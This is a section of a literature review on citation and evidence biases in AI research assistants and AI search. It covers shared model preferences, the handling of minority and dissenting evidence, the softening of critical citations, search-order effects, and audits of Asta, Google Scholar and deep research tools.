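Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, hid all signs of the papers' prestige from the models. The researchers chose 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded classics and obscure work. The models saw the real titles and abstracts with invented author surnames and randomly assigned years, but no venues or citation counts.

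The experiment tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each of 120 prompts listed 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

The baseline was a simulated writer that cited the same number of papers from the same panels at random. It cited some papers more often than others by chance, so its most cited tenth (twelve papers) received 15.6% of its citations instead of 10%. For the models, the top tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). GPT-5 mini's most cited papers received about 28 citations each, so it cited them almost every time they appeared. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, while the random writer left essentially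 none.

The models largely preferred the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences across the 120 papers averaged 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies. In 19% of the cases where a paper appeared in a panel, none of the eleven models chose it.

The models' preferences depended mainly on content. They tended to favour papers on the core methods of knowledge distillation over papers that applied it to a particular problem, such as 3D object detection. This description relies on keyword lists that the researchers chose after seeing the results. The evidence that the text drives the choices is stronger. When the team moved titles and abstracts to other entries in the list, the citations followed the text, while the surname, year and position had little effect. Rewording the abstracts also barely changed GPT-5 mini's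 preferences.

This preference is not popularity bias as defined earlier, because the models were given no sign of which papers were prominent, and every paper came from the same range of citation counts. The models might have learned the preferences of researchers who cite core methods more often, or recognised some papers from their content. They might also have judged independently that core methods suit a general review. Alemohammad and colleagues do not identify the source of the preference.

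The effect on a neglected paper may be much the same. Every assistant could pass over a study that applies an established method to a rare problem, whatever the study's citation count. The preference can also turn into popularity bias over time if researchers copy the models' reference lists and the favoured papers gain citations. Hiding papers' prestige from the language model would not prevent this.

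The limit on citations also affects how the result applies to working tools. Asta's model extracts quotes from one paper at a time, without having to choose a fixed number of papers, so that step resembles the version of the experiment in which the models showed no preference. Competition is stronger when the reranker keeps only 50 passages or when a user asks for the ten best papers.

### Whether experts would choose differently

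The random baseline does not account for quality or relevance. Every prompt had the same broad topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and a general method is often more useful for a review of that topic than a narrow application. The models' excess over the random baseline may therefore partly reflect sound judgement.

To check this, the team gave 53 of the same prompts to eight researchers who knew the field. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations and 24.5% to 31.9% of the models', compared with 18.7% for random choice. The random baseline is higher than before because chance plays a larger part with fewer prompts. The experts had only picked papers, while the models had written reviews, so the team also had the models pick papers without writing reviews, and the models' choices remained concentrated.

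The comparison with the models is limited because the experts' choices may be unreliable. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, which meant going through 1,230 entries, many of them repeats. When the team split the experts' prompts into two random halves, the preferences in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.03, compared with at least 0.86 for the models. The experts may have considered most of the papers equally suitable or varied their choices on purpose, but tired or careless readers would produce the same pattern.

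Alemohammad and colleagues calculate that any stable preference among the experts was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's. They describe this as a test of sensitivity, not a formal confidence limit. The calculation also uses only the experts' choices and does not measure how carefully they made them. The comparison therefore shows that the models were far more consistent than these experts, but it does not show that careful experts would reject the models' choices. A better test would have many experts each judge the same panels and rate how useful each paper was.

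Using a single topic is another limitation. In the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, the effect of swapping labels ranged from 15.7% for papers on attention mechanisms to 57.8% for papers on text summarisation, with AI alignment near the low end. If results vary that much within computer science, one topic can't show how strongly models agree about papers in medicine or history. Models would probably also agree less on narrower questions.

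### Why mixing models leaves most of the excess

Combining suggestions from several models can recover papers that one model neglects, but only to the extent that the models neglect different papers.

The team compared the reference lists that models wrote for different prompts. Two random lists shared about 0.8 papers on average, and two lists from a typical model shared about 0.5 more. Spreading the prompts evenly across all eleven models cut this excess overlap by 28%.

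A simple formula shows why the gain is small. Suppose each model's preferences consist of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and that the models' own parts are unrelated. With *L* models used equally,

excess ≈ *shared* + *own*/*L*

If a single model's excess is scaled to 1 and combining eleven models leaves 0.72, the part shared by all the models must be about 0.69 and the part specific to each model about 0.31. Adding more models of the same kind would reduce only the specific part, so even a hundred models would leave about 0.69.

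The researchers then looked for the best possible mixture instead of weighting all models equally. To avoid overstating the improvement, they chose the mixture on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. It still left 55% of the typical model's excess. Most of the improvement came from dropping the eight models with the most concentrated choices, since the least concentrated model alone left only 60%. A research group could therefore gain nearly as much from choosing a suitable model as from combining several. Neither result rules out that adding a very different kind of system, such as a keyword search or a model trained to have other preferences, would reduce the excess further.

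Running one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5 mini received the same prompt twice, its reference lists shared about seven papers out of ten. The three new papers are not a reliable sign of variety, because the papers the model chose most often across all 120 prompts stayed almost the same.

### When model-written papers join the pool

Researchers increasingly use language models to write papers as well as to search for them, so the team also tested what happens when models choose from a literature that models partly wrote. After each round, the team added the models' 120 new pieces to the pool. By the end, only 120 of the 1,440 papers in the pool were real. The team used eight models from OpenAI and Google and excluded the Claude models because they could not consistently keep to the limit of ten citations over many rounds.

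Panels remained random throughout, so a citation did not make a paper more likely to appear again. The experiment therefore left out the feedback behind the Matthew effect and tested only how the models' preferences affected their choices as real papers became rarer.

On average, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times it appeared in the first round and 63% of the times it appeared in the last. Yet the share of all citations that went to real papers fell from 100% to 15.6%. Both can happen because a typical panel in the last round contained only two or three real papers among its 30. If the models cited about 63% of those, real papers would receive roughly 1.5 of each piece's ten citations.

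Competition explains part of the rise. A model that prefers real papers has to choose among many of them when they fill the panel, but can cite nearly all of them when there are only two. The team tested this by comparing panels from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. The effect was strongest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each additional real competitor lowering a real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. Two of the eight models showed no clear effect. Competition was not the only cause, since the models also cited pieces from later rounds less often than those from the first few.

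Each model still preferred some model-written pieces over others, but the models agreed much less on which ones. The correlation between their preferences was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for model-written pieces. This may be because the shared preference comes partly from what the models learned about real research in training, or because the model-written pieces differed less from one another, leaving less to agree about.

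## Experiments on minority and dissenting evidence

The papers an assistant chooses may disagree. When it writes its answer, it can leave out the less supported finding, or mention it but give it too little weight. Omission is easier to test because researchers can build a set of documents for which they know what a complete answer contains.

### When one answer has more documents

In an early test of now long-outdated models, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 trivia questions with a mix of truthful, misleading and irrelevant passages. They varied the ratio of truthful to misleading passages from 2:0 to 0:2 and found that the model tended to follow whichever answer appeared more often, a pattern they called "majority rule". Models also preferred passages that agreed with their parametric memory, even when that memory was wrong. On one set of questions,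 the then-current ChatGPT kept a wrong answer from memory in about half of cases after reading three passages that contradicted it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the number of supporting documents alone, using questions with two correct answers. Michael Jordan's year of birth, for example, is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer science professor. The researchers took 200 such questions from RAMDocs, a dataset they had built. For each question, they supplied one document supporting one answer and one, two or three supporting the other. Every document was accurate and relevant, and a response counted as correct only if it contained both answers and nothing false.

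Llama 3.3 read all the documents in one prompt, and its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model increasingly dropping the answer with only one document. That is plausible, but the score doesn't show which answer was missing. The extra documents also made the prompt longer, which can cause omissions too. A comparison with two or three documents for each answer would have separated the two causes. The drop is also fairly small, given that one answer had three times as much support as the other.

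The team's method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The first copies read the summary and can keep or revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The score stayed nearly flat as the imbalance grew. In the first round, at least, the number of opposing documents can't affect what the model extracts from a lone document. Asta's quote extraction also handles papers one at a time, so it may offer similar protection until the model starts planning and writing the report.

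Debate helped less against false documents. When the team added up to three false documents to questions with two correct answers, the ordinary prompt's score fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG scored higher, but its score also fell. On the full set of 500 RAMDocs questions, which mix ambiguity, falsehoods and irrelevant text, MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3's score only from 32.6% to 34.4%. With the aggregator, extra rounds of debate made the answers slightly more accurate but slightly less complete, so debate can also lead the system to drop a correct answer.

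A good answer lists both Michael Jordans, because the facts about one do not contradict the facts about the other. A scientific dispute is harder, because the assistant has to decide how much weight each side deserves.

### What makes a document convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave a model two web passages on a real dispute, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. One passage argued for "yes" and the other for "no", and the model had to pick an answer. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and recorded how often the model's answer matched that passage's position.

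A language model then edited the passages. Adding a line that said the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective tended to make no difference or to make it win less often. In the unedited passages, similarity to the question predicted success for every model except GPT-4.

The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore the added references, since a language model had inserted them without improving the underlying evidence. The more worrying result is that such a superficial change in relevance influenced the models so much. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may judge passages differently.

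If the preference persists, it could especially hurt dissenting papers, because they often dispute how the question is framed. For example, if a user asks whether phone use at night harms sleep, a model might favor a passage that answers in those words over one arguing that people use their phones at night because they can't sleep.

A dissenting paper also has to overcome what the model already believes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this in more than ten million trials with twelve models, on problems that ranged from arithmetic to genetics. They recorded how likely a model considered each possible answer, then gave it a suggested answer from a source such as a calculator or a user. Models adopted a suggestion more readily if they already thought it likely. A rational reader would do the same, so the question is whether models do it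 too much. In simplified form, the study's model of the process is

final odds = (prior odds)ʷ × (strength of the new evidence)

A reader who follows the rules of probability has *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' values were between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model considers the accepted answer nine times as likely as a dissenting one, a *w* of 0.5 reduces that ratio to three before the new evidence counts, so the dissenting answer needs less support than it should. By this measure, the models relied too little on their existing beliefs, which complicates the earlier finding that they stick to what they remember. However, most of these problems had answers that anyone could check, and the weights may differ for disputed scientific questions.

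Kawada and Kellis also found that, on some logic problems, models correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked only to check it, but adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. An assistant might therefore identify the flaws in a weak study and still rely on it.

### Whether reports acknowledge disagreement

A report can cite a source for every sentence and still hide a dispute, a problem that audits have also found in commercial tools. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by splitting a report into single claims and comparing each claim with every source document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it, even partially, and at least one contradicts it. Careful wording can therefore keep a claim from being conflicted. The claim that phone use harms sleep would be conflicted if some trials had found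 no effect, but the claim that most studies find harm and some trials do not would get partial support from both sides and no contradiction.

The team gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 the opposing passages for 100 of Wan and colleagues' disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Telling the models to consider all perspectives and hedge lowered that share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules about attribution and uncertainty were no more effective, and they raised the share for Qwen3.

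The measure probably exaggerates the problem. If a report says that one study found harm and another found none, the method may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the report described the dispute fairly. Detailed attribution rules encourage such sentences, which may be why the rules didn't help.

A second score, the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged 0.14 to 0.19 over all claims. About half the claims had any conflict, so probably no more than a third of the relevant documents contradicted a typical conflicted claim. The reports' unhedged claims therefore mostly agreed with the larger group of documents, as majority rule would predict, although counting partial support as support also lowers the score.

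The scores can also serve as feedback. The team tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by telling four models which claims in their first answers were conflicted and having them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when a prompt only asked it to use evidence carefully. The other three models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points over their first answers.

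Sometimes the feedback made an answer worse. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing it was illegal. ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable, so the feedback did not indicate that the larger group of documents was wrong.

### How models rewrite critical citations

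Researchers also use language models to write about earlier work, and the way a paper describes a dissenting study affects whether later readers take that study seriously. Liu and colleagues also compared the tone of citations in *Citing Less Critically*, the earlier test in which six models replaced citations in language-processing papers. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and gave the models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. The models then wrote a new sentence and named real papers to go with it. They replaced nearly 64,000 sentences this way, mostly from memory.

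Another language model then labelled each human and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. A contrasting citation could dispute a finding or name a competing method that the authors claimed to beat. Of the human sentences, 21% were supporting and 19% contrasting. In the models' versions, between 10.7% and 17.2% were contrasting. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the humans did, and GPT-5.1's share was 41%, nearly double the human share.

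When the human sentence was labeled contrasting, the models' sentences kept that label only 34.6% to 50.6% of the time. The models turned between an eighth and nearly a third of contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but only 4% to 8% of supporting sentences into contrasting ones. In one case, the human authors cited a paper to argue that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such abilities.

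Some loss was inevitable, because the models had to guess the purpose of the missing sentence, and the neighbouring sentences may not show why an author disagrees with a study. To test whether the short extracts caused the loss, the team gave GPT-5.1 the full paragraph and the paper's abstract for 600 of the gaps. The share of contrasting citations rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%, while a third of the human sentences in that sample were contrasting. This suggests the short extracts were not the main cause, but even an abstract may not include the authors' opinion of each earlier paper.

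Live web search helped GPT-5.1 find more papers, but it didn't increase the share of contrasting citations either. On nearly the same sample, contrasting citations made up 10.2% of the model's citations with search and 10.9% without it.

The labels seem reliable enough for the main result. A second language model found even fewer contrasting citations in the replacements, between 5% and 10%. Three people also labelled a small sample without knowing the models' labels. By majority vote, they classed 26% of the human sentences as contrasting, compared with 18% of GPT-5.1's replacements. They classed 37% of the human sentences and 55% of the replacements as supporting.

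The models also chose older papers to disagree with. When humans wrote a contrasting citation, the cited paper was on average just over two years old, newer than the papers they cited for other reasons. The models' contrasting references were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones. Part of this gap arises because models can't recall papers published after their training. But when the team counted only papers from before 2024, which every model could have learned about, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for other kinds.

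The paper's detailed results show that the models' preference for popular work was strongest in supporting citations, although its abstract describes it as strongest in contrasting ones. DeepSeek's supporting references had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models cited less popular papers than the humans did. Humans used contrasting citations for newer and less cited work, so having fewer contrasting citations could reduce the attention such papers get, even if the models picked the remaining ones well.

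The models looked fairer than human authors in one respect, as they showed less preference for work by the citing authors and their close collaborators. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linked by joint publications, and counted the steps between citing and cited authors. The average was 3.40 for human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models' citations. Citations to the citing authors themselves or their direct co-authors made up 7% to 10% of human citations and at most 1.6% of the models' citations.

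However, the prompts did not name the papers' authors, so the models had little chance to favour the authors' colleagues. A writing tool that is given its user's identity or earlier papers might behave differently. The network also covered only about a quarter of the human citations, and researchers with few publications were more likely to be missing from it.

The experiment covers one field, in which many contrasting citations are only claims that a new method beats an old one. It shows that models soften papers' descriptions of earlier work, but it can't show how often they would hide a contradiction between two medical trials. Human authors sometimes leave the contrary paper out altogether, which is worse than softening a criticism, as they did in the beta amyloid case.

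### How the order of results changes what an agent reads

A deep research agent usually stops long before it has read everything available. If the first documents all take the same side, they may also influence its next searches. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect by giving agents the same pool of documents in different orders. Each document had a score from −1 to +1 for the direction of its evidence, and either the supporting or the opposing documents came first.

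The team compared the average score of the documents that the agent read. On 200 questions from medical reviews, with four rounds of search, reversing the order moved this average by 0.24. In a test of Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 contentious claims, it moved the average score of the first two documents by 0.58, more than a quarter of the scale. The order also affected the agent's later queries. All paired runs started with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs had produced different ones.

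Ordinary search engines don't sort documents by their conclusions, so these figures show how much order can matter in an extreme case. A search engine that boosts highly cited papers would have a similar but weaker effect wherever those papers mostly support the accepted view.

Xiao and colleagues also devised a correction that estimates the average of the whole pool from the few documents that the agent read. It resembles the way pollsters adjust for groups that are more likely to answer the phone. If a search is twice as likely to pick each supporting document as each opposing one, a supporting document should count half as much. In its simplest form,

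estimate = *m* + average of [(score − *m*) / (*N* × *p*)]

Here *m* is a prediction of the pool's average score, made before the search. *N* is the number of documents in the pool, and *p* is the probability that the search would pick the document it did. The full version makes a separate prediction for each document and adjusts for the chance that the search would stop early.

Suppose a pool has three supporting documents (scored +1) and two opposing ones (scored −1), so its true average is 0.2. The prediction *m* is 0, and the search picks each supporting document with probability 0.25 and each opposing one with probability 0.125. If the agent reads one document per search, the uncorrected score averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 over many searches, which is too favourable. The correction changes a supporting document's score to 1/(5 × 0.25) = 0.8 and an opposing document's score to −1/(5 × 0.125)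 = −1.6. The average over many searches is then 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.2, which matches the true average.

Any single search would still give either 0.8 or −1.6, and neither is close to 0.2. The researchers therefore move the corrected estimate partway back toward the prediction, which makes it steadier but no longer exactly right on average.

On the medical questions, the adjusted method reduced the effect of order from 0.24 to 0.15 and the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. The error fell much more with Open Deep Research, from 0.573 to 0.229. But the prediction alone, made without reading any documents, had an error of 0.240 in that test, so most of the gain came from the prediction.

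Comparisons with simpler methods were also mixed. The team compared the correction with a method that only moved the estimate toward a prediction, using settings that made both equally accurate. The correction was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. In a test with up to ten rounds, a simple adjustment toward the typical score on other questions had a lower error than the correction (0.243 against 0.310) but was more sensitive to order.

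The correction also needs a complete list of the candidate documents and the probability of each choice. A developer could record these, but an ordinary user can't see them. If the search can't reach some of the documents, the correction can give only a range. For example, if a tenth of the pool is unreachable, the range is 0.2 wide, and uncertainty about the rest widens it further. Even a perfect correction recovers only the average of the documents in the pool, which may be a poor guide to the truth.

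### When the majority deserves to win

Following the majority makes sense when documents are about equally reliable and their errors are independent. Suppose each study of a yes-or-no question has a 65% chance of being right, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If three studies support yes and one supports no, the probability that yes is correct is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or about 78%. An assistant should then favor yes but still report the dissenting study. But if the three studies repeat the result of a single experiment, there is only one independent result on each side, and the probability is 50%.

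Most cases are somewhere in between. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements that are equally precise and whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Together, *k* such measurements are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. In the earlier example, 45 studies linked evening screen use to poor sleep and five found no link. If the errors of the 45 have a correlation of 0.2, those studies are worth 45/9.8, or about 4.6 independent ones. That is slightly less than the other five if their errors are independent and they are equally precise. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation no number of them can be worth more than five.

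Studies can share errors without sharing data or authors. If 45 studies of screen time and poor sleep all asked people to estimate their own screen time, and poor sleepers tend to overestimate theirs, every study would exaggerate the link. An assistant that counted the papers would treat them as 45 separate confirmations.

One possible remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with four recent models on artificial problems where the correct probability was known. Two sources each issued three reports, every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3.0 independent reports when their errors were unrelated. This fell to 1.7, then 1.3, as the dependence grew, and to 1.0 when the reports were effectively copies.

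When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without being told to count each source once. When given that instruction, they followed it and discarded good evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction much less closely, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated but better when the reports were copies. A blanket instruction to ignore repeated sources can therefore make a good model less accurate.

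Real papers don't state how closely their errors are related, so an assistant would have to infer this from shared data, methods and authors. Authorship alone can be misleading. In the beta amyloid case, one laboratory wrote all four supportive papers and two of the six contrary ones, so counting that laboratory only once would mean assigning it to one side.

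## Audits of academic search engines and working assistants

The experiments described so far tested memory, search, selection and writing separately. In a working assistant these steps interact, so one step may add to another's bias or cancel it. In an audit, researchers question the finished product and examine its answers. This is more realistic than a laboratory test, but the researchers usually can't see which papers the product found and rejected, or at which step it rejected them.

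### Citation counts in academic search engines

Any bias in a search engine's ranking limits what an assistant built on it can cite. Google does not publish the ranking formula of Google Scholar, so researchers have tried to infer it from search results. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) concluded that citations were the main factor but not the only one. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2018) examined 64,000 documents collected through searches by publication year, without subject terms. Citation counts correlated with positions in the results at −0.67, so highly cited documents tended to appear near the top.

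That figure probably overstates how much citations matter in ordinary searches. The searches behind it had no subject terms, so Google Scholar had little else to rank by, whereas a search for a rare sleep disorder gives it words to match. Google may also have changed its ranking since, so these studies are better evidence of its past ranking than of its current one.

Ai2 has been more open about Semantic Scholar, but how it currently ranks search results is still uncertain. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa quote a later description of the database as emphasising highly cited and recent papers, but the paper they cite for it, by Kinney and colleagues, doesn't contain that description or give any ranking factors for search. The best evidence is therefore still Feldman's account of the 2020 version.

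To guard against the Matthew effect, the team in 2020 swapped results at random to measure how much position alone drew clicks. It then corrected for this in training so that the model would not simply learn to repeat earlier rankings. But the team also fixed the direction in which every feature except a paper's age could move its score. If more citations could raise a score but not lower it, as seems likely, the model could never learn from clicks that users sometimes prefer the less cited of two otherwise identical matches.

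Kinney and colleagues describe how Semantic Scholar recommends new papers. The system starts with about a million papers from the past 60 days, so it ranks new papers only against each other. It picks about 500 that are closest in content to papers the user has marked as relevant, then ranks them by text, without using citation counts.

Other tools use prestige openly. According to its documentation, the search tool Keenious first ranks papers by meaning and keywords, then makes modest adjustments for citations and other signals among papers of similar relevance. For a broad question, those adjustments could decide the order. *SPAR* (2025) describes a paper-searching agent that gives prestige a larger role. One of its reranking prompts instructs the language model to favour prestigious venues and highly cited authors while keeping "reasonable relevance" to the question.

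Boosting highly cited papers may not bring results closer to what human authors cite. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested this with review articles. The researchers combined an embedding search's ranking of passages with a ranking based on citation counts. At every weight they tried, the combined ranking generally recovered fewer of the papers that the reviews had cited. Ranking by date had a similar effect. Among papers already close in meaning, the review writers apparently had no strong preference for famous ones. People writing other kinds of papers may behave differently.

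### Ten questions put to Asta twice

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about the study of science itself, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. They asked each question on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November, with the same settings, computer and location. Asta's reports contained 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second.

In the first round, 56 of these references (21.4%) had more than 100 citations and 28 (10.7%) had none. The median citation count per question ranged from 4 to 62, but a few highly cited papers often pulled the average much higher. For the h-index question, the median was 21 and the average 287. The audit reports the same ten medians for both rounds, although the lists of references changed, so one set is probably a copying error. In each round, between 22% and 23% of references were published in 2023 or later.

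The lists were much more stable for some questions than for others:

| Subject of the question | References in first round | References in second round | References in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of webometrics | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Effect of open access on citations | 38 | 29 | 13 |
| Schools of thought in research evaluation | 22 | 26 | 21 |

Two people who asked the open-access question four days apart would have seen 54 different papers between them, more than either saw alone. This instability makes a report hard to reproduce, but it can spread attention across more papers. But if the classics appear every time and only the lesser-known papers change, the classics keep their advantage. The audit does not report whether the references that appeared in both rounds had more citations than the others.

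The audit's main weakness is its lack of a baseline. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa did not compare Asta's references with those in human reviews on the same questions, or with the papers that Asta found and left out. A median of 21 citations would suggest popularity bias if most of the relevant papers had five, and the opposite if most had 100. Asta does cite some obscure papers, but the audit cannot establish whether it cites as many as it should. The questions also came from one small field, so the figures may not apply to medicine or physics.

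The journals *Scientometrics* and *PLOS ONE* and the preprint server arXiv together supplied 29% of the references in the first round. The auditors considered the share from multidisciplinary journals and arXiv too high. Access may explain part of that share, because *PLOS ONE* and arXiv are free to read and Asta's full-text search covers only open papers.

### Asta's citations compared with those of human authors

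Ai2 publishes a running count of how often Asta cites each paper, which allows a much larger comparison. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) describes 4,951,364 citations to 2,072,623 papers in Asta's reports on 113,292 questions, asked over about seven months. The most cited was the 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, with 919 citations, so even this paper appeared in fewer than 1% of the reports.

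The team compared Asta's citations with those in papers published during the same period. Human authors made far more citations, so the team randomly sampled them to match Asta's total. It kept only papers that both Asta and the human authors had cited, ranked them separately for each group, and calculated the share of citations that went to the top-ranked papers in each list.

| Most cited papers | Share of Asta's citations | Share of human authors' citations |
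|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 7.1% | 18.3% |
| Top 1% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Top 10% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
| Top 50% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

Ai2 published these corrected figures in November 2026. The first version exaggerated the difference by comparing Asta with the full set of human citations, which gave 9.2% against 30.6% for the top 1%. The gap is smaller in the corrected figures but still present.

Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the top 0.5% of papers, or about 2,000 papers. Those between the top 0.5% and the top 10% received nearly the same share of Asta's citations (29.7%) as of human ones (31.4%). Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that Asta may find relevant but less famous work, or that human authors routinely cite a few foundational papers whatever their topic. The second explanation fits well with a gap concentrated in so few papers. A researcher may cite a standard statistical method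 in every paper, but someone who asks Asta about phones and sleep doesn't need to read about that method.

This is some of the best evidence on aggregate diversity because it covers what a whole population of users received. It weakens the concern that a widely shared assistant must send everyone to the same few papers. Asta spread its citations more evenly even though it adds papers cited in the passages it quotes, which should favour classics.

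However, the comparison measures concentration rather than popularity bias, because it ranked papers by how often Asta cited them, not by how famous they already were. An assistant that cited 10,000 famous papers equally often and ignored everything else would look perfectly even. The comparison also required at least one citation from each side, which excluded papers that only Asta had cited, probably including many obscure ones.

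The questions also affect the result. According to Ai2, most of Asta's users are AI researchers, while the human citations came from papers in general. The variety of the questions may also have spread the citations more widely. Ai2 has an interest in a favourable result, but its data are public, so others can check the work. In an early release, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that 55.2% of the papers Asta cited were published in 2020 or later. This is reassuring about recent work in general but gives little information about papers only a few weeks old.

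### Less popular websites in AI web search

Researchers also use general AI search tools, which tend to cite somewhat less popular websites than ordinary search does. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Of the websites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems.

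The difference in website popularity between ordinary search and the AI systems was small and depended on the system. Among websites in the top million, where a lower rank means a more popular site, the median rank was 2,352 for ordinary search and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar, which always searches. The median was 1,124 for a version of GPT-4o that could answer without searching and often did.

On average, 53% of the websites cited by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary results, were not among the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were not in the top 100. Later audits had similar findings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the websites cited by AI Overviews did not appear on the first page. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found that ordinary search was more likely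 than generative search to return popular sites or those of governments and educational institutions.

Grossman's audit also found biases unrelated to popularity. Google's AI systems were more likely than its ordinary search to return content owned by Google. AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google had access to their content. If the same happens with scientific publishers, a paper could lose attention because of its publisher's policy on crawlers.

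*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the sources that AI search engines cited. About 16% of the sources appeared to be AI-generated, and the 25 most cited websites supplied only 2.9% of these. Citing less popular sites can therefore mean citing machine-written pages instead of overlooked research. The result doesn't prove that less cited websites are worse, since they may also supply most of the human-written sources, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes.

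Website popularity is also a poor measure of a paper's prominence. An uncited preprint may be on arXiv, a very popular site, while a classic paper may be on a professor's little-visited home page. These audits mostly used everyday queries, and even the science questions in Kirsten and colleagues' test were basic ones about computing.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

Citing more sources does not guarantee a broader answer. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI answers covered about as many concepts as ordinary search results, and fewer when the query was ambiguous. On questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. With ordinary search, all ten first-page results took the same position for only 16% of questions, so a reader could usually see some disagreement. However, a plain answer is often right, since some questions were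 simple matters of fact, such as whether two Spanish regions share a border.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested search tools and deep research agents more directly on contested questions. In August 2025, they gave these systems 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

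| System | One-sided answers | Average number of sources | Average number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 18.3 | 141.6 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7.7 | 30.1 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 57.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 13.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 33.2 | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 3.6 | 36.7 |

You.com's agent listed more than seven times as many sources as Perplexity's and gave one-sided answers just as often. It left about two-thirds of its sources uncited, so many of them may have had no effect on the answer. Deep research gave one-sided answers less often than the same company's ordinary search. The rate fell from 69.7% to 54.7% for GPT-5 and from over 83% to 63.1% for Perplexity.

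Answer length probably accounts for part of GPT-5's lead. If each statement had a 1% chance of presenting the other side, an answer with 142 statements would have a 76% chance of including at least one such statement, and an answer with 24 would have a 21% chance. The measure also counts a long report as balanced if it contains a single sentence of dissent, so it can't show whether the other side got fair weight.

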